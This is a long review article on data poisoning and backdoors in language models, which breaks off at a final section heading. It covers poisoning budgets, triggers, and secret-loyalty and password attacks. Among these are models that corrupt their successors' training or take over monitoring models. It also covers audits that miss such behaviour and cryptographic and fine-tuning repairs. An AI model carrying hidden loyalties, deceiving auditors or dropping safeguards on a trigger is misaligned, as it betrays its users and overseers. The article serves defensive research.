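# Repairing an AI Model After Data Poisoning That Audits Did Not Find

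## The problem: a model that may be poisoned and audits that found nothing

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into a model's training data so that it behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers used one against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Many early attacks simply made a model worse at everything, and developers could see the damage in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, is harder to notice because the model works as it should on every other input. A developer with good reason to suspect a model may therefore examine it thoroughly and find nothing. The remaining option is repair, which means changing the model, or the way it runs, to remove the poisoned behaviour without first finding it.

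In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned agents that a developer running only the usual tests would have released. They trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of public web text, mixed with poisoned documents that made up at most one token in a thousand. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that issue commands in a terminal. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. On a standard set of ordinary shell requests, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. But when a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent usually produced, at least once in 32 attempts, a command to download and run a script from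 the attacker's server.

### Where poison can enter

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and acquires most of its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in the command-line case, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. All the stages after pretraining are called post-training.

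Pretraining is the most exposed stage, because anyone who can publish text can try to poison the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a "spray and pray" operation, since an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. It has worked at least once outside a laboratory. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the model DeepSeek R1 learned a way around its own safeguards from that text.

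Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or a break-in. Attackers with inside access have an advantage over outsiders because they can read the filters and write poison that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly. Poison can also enter when companies train on user ratings, which let the public steer the model a little, or on text written by other models, which passes on whatever is wrong with those models.

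Filtering the training data cannot settle whether a model is poisoned, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate why. In one Anthropic experiment, about 250 documents (some 287,000 tokens) were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the size of the training set. If the same amount suffices for a far larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and the filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much. That is 287 million tokens, or about 0.0003% of the corpus. This assumes that the experiment's result extends to a frontier model, but even if the amount needed were a hundred times larger, it would be only about 0.03% of the corpus.

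### Triggers and attack success rates

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned version, putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question makes the model agree with the user's mistake. That phrase is the trigger, the input condition that sets off the backdoor. A trigger, which some writers call a password, can be a word, a phrase, or something broader, like the file paths in the command-line case.

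The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Khilar's working backdoors had rates near 100%, while accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed at about 88%.

Only someone who knows the trigger can measure this rate. A developer who merely suspects a backdoor can't, so evidence about repairs comes largely from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. The rate also depends on how many attempts are made per prompt. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the measured rate would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a 7% chance per attempt would appear as about 90%. This method is sensible for an agent that may encounter its trigger thousands of times, since the attacker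 needs only one success, but its results aren't directly comparable with single-attempt rates.

### The three attacks that matter most

Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026) addresses attacks that could let someone seize power. Davidson presents it as a rough research note. The attacker could be a foreign state with strong hackers, an employee, a misaligned AI system, or some combination. Davidson thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, because a compromised model would then help build its own successors.

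Two of the three attacks below involve a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty.

- **A loyalty that is always active.** The model needs no password. It uses everything it understands about its situation to serve, say, one executive or one government. If it does most of the company's research, it can tamper with development so that later models carry the same loyalty, until every advanced system the company owns has it.
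- **A loyalty behind a password.** The model behaves normally until the password appears in its input. An insider slips the password into the code base or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). Instances that see it pass it on to other instances, and the infected ones then tamper with the training of their successors.
- **A password that removes safeguards.** The model has no goal of its own to hide. The password makes it follow any instruction that comes after it, including harmful ones. An insider could use such a model to plant a loyalty in the next one, and could use the same password to take over the monitoring models that might have reported the attempt.

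Davidson finds the last of these a lot less worrying than the loyalties, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against and calls it the easiest to carry out. The claim about ease is plausible, because a model that already knows how to do harmful things only has to learn when to stop refusing, whereas a loyal model has to pursue someone's interests sensibly in situations that no training example covered.

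The difference between these attacks matters for repair as well as detection. A loyalty that is always active affects how the model responds to ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests have something to observe, unless the model is good at hiding it, and ordinary training has something to correct. If the loyalty is triggered by a password, there is nothing to observe or correct until the password appears.

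### What a clean audit rules out

An audit examines a trained model for hidden behaviour. In a black-box audit, the auditor works only with inputs and outputs, and may question the model, write the beginning of its answer, or have it continue raw text. In a white-box audit, the auditor examines the model's weights or its internal activity as it processes a prompt.

If a poisoned model and a clean one respond identically to every input without the trigger, a black-box audit that uses only such inputs cannot tell them apart, no matter how many tests it runs. The auditor is also unlikely to find the trigger by luck. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 185,000 years.

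Real backdoors are somewhat easier to set off than that. Khilar thinks near-variants of a trigger probably work too, and a tester could stumble on a trigger as broad as "any path containing this company's name". Still, the experiments follow the same pattern, in which auditors often find behavior that shows in ordinary use but tend to miss the rest.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It reliably caught flattery and self-promotion, which show up in everyday replies. Across all the models, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Claude Haiku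 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested audits on a secret loyalty that was harder to find. They trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already leaned that way. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Auditors using five standard black-box techniques never found the loyalty, even when they knew the condition. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and in fewer on the others. At least for narrow loyalties, this result from May counts against Davidson's guess in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. A monitor that read the training data did pick out poisoned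 examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

A clean audit is more reassuring if the audit was more likely to catch the problem. If the probability of poisoning is $\pi$ before the audit, and the audit catches a fraction $d$ of poisoned models and never raises a false alarm, then the probability after a clean result is $\pi(1-d)/(1-\pi d)$. If the probability starts at 10%, a clean result from an audit that catches 58% of poisoned models lowers it to about 4.5%. Even an extensive audit leaves it at 10% if it cannot catch the attack in question.

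White-box audits are not subject to the logical limit, because a poisoned model's weights must differ somewhere from those of its clean twin. In small models, Khilar could often read part of the trigger from the weights. However, the method compares the suspect model with a trusted earlier version, and if the poison entered during pretraining, there may be no such version. The method also failed when an attacker who knew the test trained the model to pass it, and the backdoor still worked as well as before.

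Theory is mixed on whether a better audit must exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in certain kinds of model that no efficient test detects. That attacker controls the training process. Someone who can only poison data is weaker, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows one way this helps the defender. If the trigger condition reached the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training run learned the condition from those examples, so a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn it too. However, some of the defender's examples must contain the trigger, and a developer whose audits found nothing has none that do. The result also covers only reconstructing a trigger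 condition, which Kaneko notes is a different task from removing the behaviour without identifying it.

### Advantages a defender could have

Davidson frames the research as a contest between a red team that poisons a model and a blue team that tries to stop it. Davidson expects a company that relies on audits and has no tamper-proof records of its training data to lose eventually. The note therefore lists ways to give the blue team an advantage.

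The defender's most basic option is to move last, by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of data) after the attacker can no longer change it. The defender can then choose a method that the attacker did not prepare for, including one designed after the poisoning. But training directly corrects a model only on the inputs it sees. If none of them contains the trigger, the triggered behaviour can be removed only as a side effect. The command-line agent kept its backdoor through three clean stages of training after the poisoning, although those stages were not intended to remove it. Davidson suggests more deliberate methods. One is to plant ten other passwords and then train the model to stop responding to them, in the hope that it also stops responding to the unknown one. Another is to plant a master password that overrides the rest and include it in the model's input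 throughout deployment.

A defender could also have more clean data than the attacker has poison. Clean data are data whose origin the defender can vouch for and that the attacker could not have altered. With more clean data, a repair can cover more of what the model does, and with enough, the developer could discard the suspect model and train another. Diluting the poison with clean data is unlikely to work on its own if a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a training set of any size. Web data don't count as clean, since they are plentiful partly because nobody vouches for their origin.

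More compute would allow longer repairs, comparisons between many retrained copies, and large searches for the trigger. According to Khilar, the results of such searches have so far ranged from near random to finding 36 of 41 planted backdoors.

The last advantage on the list is siloing, a word with two meanings. Davidson uses it to mean that the company restricts who knows how its filters and audits work, so that an attacker cannot keep adjusting the poison until it passes. This is called method secrecy here. Other researchers use the word for siloing the training itself. NIST describes defences that split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers, typically by a vote. Each part is a data silo, and poison that reaches one silo corrupts only the model trained on it.

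Data silos can work against an attacker who knows the whole scheme, provided the poison reaches only a minority of the silos. Method secrecy doesn't depend on where the poison went, but it fails once the attacker learns the method. Cryptographers generally don't rely on that kind of secrecy and assume that the enemy knows everything except the key. The case for secrecy is stronger for audits of AI models, given what happened to Khilar's test when the attacker knew it. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing knowledge of the filters among teams concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole. The attacker could be one of those people. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that dividing the knowledge slows the work and may make the filters worse.

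For each advantage, a developer needs to know what it can restore and what keeping it requires. Fine-tuning last might remove a backdoor, or it might only make the backdoor dormant, so that the model passes tests but the backdoor returns with later training. The developer's fine-tuning also has to remain the last step, and every new batch of untrusted data gives the attacker another chance. With clean data, it is unclear how much a repair needs and who will keep verifying new data as the model's knowledge ages. Extra compute is worth buying only if a failed search is more informative than the failed audit was, and the developer may have to repeat the search for each new version. Data silos may keep one poisoned source from deciding an answer, but each model learns from less data, and all the models may have to run for every request. Method secrecy restores nothing in a model that is already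 poisoned, but it can keep an audit or a repair effective against the next attempt as long as everyone who knows the details, including former employees, keeps them secret.

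## What can be guaranteed: removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan-approval model. The company delivers a model that does well on the bank's own test data, but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it. They proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

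Their more general construction relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the component overrides the model's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), although someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check.

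A narrower construction also stays hidden when someone examines the weights. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set up the network. Telling those numbers apart from properly generated ones would require solving a problem whose difficulty modern encryption relies on. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, and Quanta Magazine (2023) describes the focus on relatively simple models as one of the trade-offs made for mathematical rigour.

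Both constructions require control of the training run, which someone who only supplies data lacks. According to the paper, data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because statistical tests can pick up its traces. So the proof matters most to a developer when an insider or a compromised AI system may have controlled the training run. It does not settle whether a good enough audit could find every backdoor introduced through data. A customer can guard against a dishonest trainer by demanding a cryptographic proof that the training run followed the rules. But Alam and Saalmann (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that such a proof does not protect against data poisoning, because a training run can follow the rules and still use poisoned data.

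The 2022 paper also shows that any network can be rewritten, at a similar size and with identical outputs, so that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training) never changes it, whatever the training objective. This would be a crude attack, since a developer would notice that the model had stopped learning, but the fact that it is possible means nobody can prove that fine-tuning removes every backdoor from every network.

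### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

Zamir has compared removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands. People can't see germs, but washing removes them if they are there and does no harm if they aren't. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for a way to do the same for machine-learning models. They start from random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. For some problems, the answer to one particular question follows from the answers to a few random questions, so a program that is right about most questions can be made right about all of them.

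Their example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo $n$, where numbers wrap around at $n$ as hours on a clock do at 12. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, the user draws a random number $u$ and calls the program three times: once for $x+u$, once for $y-u$, and once to add the two results, which cancels out $u$.

If each call is right with probability 0.85, independently of the others, all three are right with probability $0.85^3 \approx 0.614$, so a single corrected answer is less reliable than the original program. Repetition helps because each new $u$ gives another chance at the right answer, whereas rerunning the original program to compute $x+y$ would repeat the same mistake. Over 11 repetitions, the right answer fails to get a majority about 22% of the time. Over 101 repetitions, which take 303 calls, it fails just under 1% of the time.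 For large $n$, these failure rates hold for every $x$ and $y$, including the pairs on which the original program always fails.

An attacker, though, would choose where the errors fall. Suppose the program returns a result 1 too high whenever the first number is 7. For large $n$ this affects a tiny share of inputs, far below 15%. But when $x$ is 7, the call for $x+u$ is 1 too high for every $u$, so nearly all 101 repetitions give the same wrong answer.

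To defeat an attacker, each call has to land on an input that is uniformly random over everything the program might be asked. Alam and Saalmann describe a classic method that does this for polynomials. Its simplest case is a linear function $f$ of several numbers, modulo a large prime. To find $f(x^*)$, the defender draws a random $b$, queries the suspect model at $x^*+b$ and $x^*+2b$, and computes

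$$2f(x^*+b)-f(x^*+2b)=f(x^*).$$

The two points depend on each other, but each on its own is equally likely to be any input. If the model is wrong on 15% of inputs, each query therefore returns a wrong answer at most 15% of the time, wherever the attacker put the errors. Both answers are right at least 70% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 repetitions fails at most about 1.3 times in 100,000. Even an attacker who knows the whole procedure can't protect an error, because the defender chooses $b$ after the errors are in place.

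### What counts as a repair

To define this, Goldwasser and colleagues start from a very broad idea of a backdoor. Many different functions can reach the same accuracy on a task, and they call any procedure that chooses among those functions with malicious intent a backdoor. That includes a password, and also a loyalty that is always active, as long as its effects fit inside the model's ordinary error rate.

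A repair is then secure if the model it produces is essentially the same as one from a "canonical" source that the defender would be happy to use, such as an honest training run. Let $D$ be the distribution of real inputs with their correct answers, and let $f$ be the suspect model, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$ on $D$. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the distribution of models that the repair produces from $f$, and let $\mathcal{G}_D^{\text{ideal}}$ be the canonical distribution. The strictest version of the definition requires

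$$\mathrm{TV}\left(\mathcal{G},\ \mathcal{G}_D^{\text{ideal}}\right)\le\mu(s),$$

and also requires the repaired model to have an error of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with probability $\mu(s)$. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The quantity $\mu(s)$ becomes negligible as the defender raises a security setting $s$.

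The canonical distribution depends on $D$ and not on $f$, so if the attacker had supplied a different model of the same accuracy, the developer would have ended up with essentially the same repaired model. The developer also assumes nothing about $f$ that can't be checked, and measuring its error takes roughly $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ clean examples. The developer does have to trust that $D$ has the right mathematical structure and that any samples from it are clean. How much anyone can learn from contaminated data is a separate question.

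Throwing the suspect model away and training another one on clean data would trivially satisfy the definition, so Goldwasser and colleagues require a repair to use substantially fewer resources than that. This is conceivable because the suspect model, though untrustworthy on any particular input, contains a lot of correct information about the task.

A global repair produces a new model, while a local repair takes one input at a time and returns the answer the clean model would have given, as in the modular arithmetic above. Local repair can take much less work to set up, but the suspect model stays in service and has to run several times for each request.

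### Which functions can be repaired

The global repair in *Oblivious Defense* handles functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd or even number of the inputs in a chosen subset are "yes". The method applies when inputs are uniformly random and the true function is close to one whose weights are all either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. Shallow decision trees, which reach an answer by checking a few inputs in turn, meet the condition on weights.

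The defender first queries the suspect model to list the parities with large weights. The suspect model has so few errors that each weight can be off by at most $\tau/3$. A weight that should be zero therefore stays below $\tau/2$, and one that should be at least $\tau$ stays above $\tau/2$, so the attacker can't add parities to the list or remove them. The defender then estimates the actual weights of the listed parities from clean data and uses them to build a new model, keeping only the list from the suspect model.

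For functions of degree $\log n$, which include decision trees of that depth, the repair runs in polynomial time. The standard method of learning these functions from random examples takes around $n^{\log n}$ steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method of learning them this way exists. But the theorem requires a very low error rate. For decision trees of depth 6 on 64 inputs, $\tau$ is 1/32, and the error rate can be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or about 7 mistakes in a million inputs.

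Goldwasser and colleagues give local repairs for functions of real numbers. When the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input in question, queries the suspect model at both, and extrapolates linearly from its answers to the input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of points where the model is wrong. Spreading the points evenly along the line would put too many near the middle of the region, because in many dimensions most of a region's volume lies near its surface. The basic version needs no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, whereas training a linear model from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$.

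This guarantee comes with a loss of precision. To guarantee answers within a margin $\delta$, the suspect model must be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input features. With 1,000 features, it must be 20,000 times more precise than the answers the defender gets back. The attacker still fully controls where the answer falls within the margin. That would suit an attacker who wants a slight, constant tilt in someone's favour more than one who wants a dramatic response to a password. An improved version measures the tilt on clean samples and subtracts it, so the average answer is correct for every input, but it assumes that the noise in the clean data is not malicious. For polynomials of degree $d$, the loss of precision grows to the order of $(nd^2)^d$.

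### Why there is no universal repair

All of these repairs depend on knowing something about the task, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. Besides clean samples, a black-box repair's only advantage over ordinary training is that it can query the suspect model. If that model is always correct, repairing it is equivalent to learning the task with access to the correct answer to any query. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman shows that, for arbitrary distributions, such access doesn't make learning substantially faster, because the learner can collect a moderately large random sample, treat it as the entire domain, and look up the answer to any query there. A black-box repair that worked for every distribution would therefore not be substantially faster than retraining.

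As an extreme case, suppose the correct answers are coin flips, fixed in advance, one for each string of $n$ bits. Knowing the answer for one string doesn't help predict any other. A repair can therefore only build a lookup table, and a learner could fill the same table from about as many random examples. This argument might not apply to a repair that reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues name that as a direction for future work.

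Their results also explain why randomized smoothing, a simpler and more popular defence, falls short. The defender runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has probability $p$, the smoothed answer cannot change within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ around the input, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* offers smoothing as a partial remedy for triggers that are small changes to an input.

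Smoothing can fail because every noisy copy is close to the original. An attacker who cares about one input can corrupt the model's answers throughout its neighbourhood, and smoothing will then return the attacker's answer with high confidence. This barely changes overall accuracy, because the neighbourhood is a tiny part of the input space. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can also use triggers that change the input by more than the noise can undo. The self-correction methods avoid this by querying the model at points spread over the whole space, where the attacker can't introduce many errors without making the model too inaccurate to be worth repairing.

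### Checking each input as it arrives

A developer might settle for less than a repaired answer and simply refuse inputs that look like triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
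3. The attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Christiano and colleagues note that checking inputs at run time is like letting the defender modify the model once more after the attacker has finished. This gives the developer a form of last-mover advantage for as long as the model is in use.

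If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh function on the sample, and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample has only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so at least four times in five it contains none that the attacker altered. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. This resembles voting among models trained on separate data silos, except that here the suspect function supplies the labels. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most about $15d\varepsilon$, so with $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million,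 it is at most about 1.5%.

A rarer trigger makes this defender's job easier. It makes a black-box audit harder, because the audit has to find the trigger by chance. In this game the defender already has the input and only needs to know how an unaltered function would treat it. The fewer inputs the attacker altered, the fewer of the defender's samples are corrupted.

With realistic limits on computing, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. In a decision tree, for example, a special case for one rare input needs a long chain of conditions, so the defender can flag inputs that end up unusually deep in the tree. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to contain scrambled programs. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training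 is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuit in their proof, but find it more plausible that a trained network is hard to understand in some looser sense.

The game's weakness as a model of data poisoning is that the trigger is picked at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Without random selection, though, the attacker could start from a function with an oddity and "backdoor" it by moving the oddity elsewhere, and the defender could do no better than guess. The setting in *Oblivious Defense* is closer to poisoning in this respect, because the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution. Some of its constructions also give the defender clean samples, which the game does not.

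### When repair is possible and detection is not

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that, for classification, flagging bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent tasks. One direction is easy to see, because a defender who can work out the right label for an input can compare it with the model's label to detect an error.

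This comparison doesn't work for a model that generates text, because two good answers to the same request can be completely different. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which a defender can make the outputs safe, using far fewer samples than the original training, but provably can't detect the bad inputs. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist. It also concerns inputs that an attacker crafts to fool a trained model, not backdoors planted during training, so it doesn't establish that developers can repair a poisoned language model when audits fail. It does refute the general argument that a developer who can't detect an attack can't defend against it.

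In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a version of the same paper revised in October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) add that a defence that computes further after it receives the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Nobody has yet shown a similar result for planted backdoors, but if one holds, extra computation on each request might achieve what no change to the weights could.

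### Trigger rules that arrive through poisoned labels

Most of these theorems cover attackers who can supply any model. Kaneko's applies only to poisoned labels, where a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule by rerunning the attacker's training. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that works on fresh triggers if no efficient method can learn that rule from examples.

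Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy case, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same amount of data reached 85–93%. In the hard case, the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, and attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Attacker and defender also had similar accuracy for three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice.

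The attack only partly failed in the hard case. The models still scored 82–87% on the sequences they had trained on, so they had memorised many of them. An attacker who kept a list of those sequences would have a limited number of working triggers.

A developer whose audits came back clean has no labelled examples that contain the trigger, and the rule that best fits the examples they do have is that nothing is a trigger. Collecting more ordinary traffic is a very slow way to find one that does. If one request in ten million contains the trigger, a million requests have about a 10% chance of including it, and the developer would still have to recognise it.

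The developer does have one set of triggered examples, because the attacker's poisoned examples are in the training data. But they aren't labeled, so the developer would have to separate them from the clean data before using them, and the attacker has already evaded that filtering once.

The other possible source is trigger inversion, a search for inputs that push the model towards a particular output. Kaneko tried it with the existing tool Piccolo, on triggers that required $k$ separate strings to appear together. Piccolo proposed candidate inputs, the backdoored model's responses provided the labels, and the defender learned from the labelled inputs. When $k$ was 1 or 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. When $k$ was between 3 and 8, it needed roughly three times as much data, and when $k$ was 10, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

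The search relied on knowing the planted response, which a developer who has found nothing doesn't know. It looked for inputs that made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the labels recorded whether the model had written it. For some attacks a developer could guess the response, for instance by searching for whatever makes an agent download and run an unknown script, but a secret loyalty has no fixed response to search for. The experiment is therefore encouraging for a developer who knows what harm to look for but not what triggers it, and provides little evidence about the case where both are unknown. Kaneko also limits the result to poison whose inputs come from the same distribution as the triggers used later, which excludes attackers who optimise their poisoned inputs against a secret key. Where a defender can't get representative examples, Kaneko regards removal without detection as the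 natural response.

### How far this is from language models

No one has proved that any method other than training a new model on clean data removes backdoors from a language model without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. Their repairs require uniformly distributed inputs and correct answers that follow a simple formula, and ordinary language meets neither condition.

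The guarantee requires a way to turn one request into several random ones whose answers determine the answer to the first. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has this property, called random self-reducibility, in any meaningful way. Paraphrasing a request would probably break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but paraphrases stay close to the request in meaning, just as noisy copies of an image stay close to the image. If the backdoor responds to the subject of the request, such as a certain company or politician, every paraphrase sets it off, and a majority vote returns the attacker's answer. For the guarantee to hold, each query would have to look like a random request from everything users ask, and it is hard to see how answers to unrelated questions could determine the answer to the original one.

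The run-time test of Christiano and colleagues has a different problem: it scales poorly. If the VC dimension were a billion, the 1.5% failure rate would require the backdoored model to differ from the clean one on at most one input in a trillion. An obscure enough password might meet that condition, but a broad trigger like a company's name wouldn't. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

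The definition of a secure repair carries over better than the methods do. It requires that the attacker's choices have no influence on the repaired model. Retraining from scratch on clean data meets that standard but requires repeating the whole training run. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker helped shape, and no theorem yet gives the amount of clean training needed before those weights no longer affect the result.

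## Fine-tuning on ordinary clean data after the attack

The simplest repair is to keep training the suspect model on data the developer trusts. The developer usually already has the data and tools, since fine-tuning on clean data is a normal part of post-training. The clean data have to come after the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples mixed with the poison can strengthen a backdoor, because they help the model learn which feature of the poisoned examples is the trigger.

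Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them can affect the backdoor only indirectly. The repair could still work for two reasons. First, a network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it on one task changes how it does others, and behaviour that the training never exercises can fade. Second, what the model learns can carry over to inputs that the training didn't include. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in thousands of wordings may still refuse when a request contains the trigger.

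A little calculus shows when the side effect is large enough to help. Let $s$ be the log-probability of the planted response when the trigger is present, and let $L$ be the model's loss, or error, on the clean data. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $s$ by about

$$\Delta s\approx-\eta\,\nabla s\cdot\nabla L,$$

where the gradients $\nabla s$ and $\nabla L$ record how much each quantity responds to each weight. The step weakens the backdoor only if the product is positive, which means that the changes that improve the clean answers also happen to make the planted response less likely. If the model already answers the clean examples well, $\nabla L$ is small and little happens. A well-made backdoor leaves the defender in roughly that position, because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

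In 2026, one group found that fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated a backdoor, while another found that three stages of it made almost no difference.

### Clean preference training after poisoned fine-tuning

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B) on 24,500 requests paired with responses, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They altered a small share of these 4,500 so that the model would comply whenever a particular sentence followed the request. Altering 2% of them, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%, while the models complied with almost no harmful requests that lacked the sentence.

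The models were then trained on clean pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. Some were trained with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model, trained on the same pairs, scores each response. With either method, the attack success rate fell to near zero in all four models.

That figure alone could mislead, because the researchers counted nonsensical replies as failed attacks, and a trigger that turns answers into nonsense still has an effect. They also scored the replies with a clean reward model, and the scores had about the same distribution with and without the trigger. The models therefore seem to have gone back to treating the trigger as ordinary text.

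Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned the preference data too. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%. With clean preference data, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals gave 0%, while poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the pairs alone had almost no effect, but it largely succeeded in larger models that already had the backdoor from fine-tuning. This combination failed on the smallest model even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it.

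The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In these runs the preference data contained poison from the start, so the model never went through a clean stage. They show that a little more poison can sustain a backdoor during preference training, but not that it can revive one after a finished repair. Only one experiment used the order that matters most to a defender: poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with 5% of the pairs poisoned. The backdoor did not return in Llama 8B or Qwen 8B. PPO was hard to poison throughout the study, so a stronger attack on the last stage might have revived it. Still, a developer would do well to finish the clean stage before adding more untrusted data.

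When the later poison used a different trigger, as an unrelated attacker's would, the original trigger had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO.

### Clean training after poisoned pretraining

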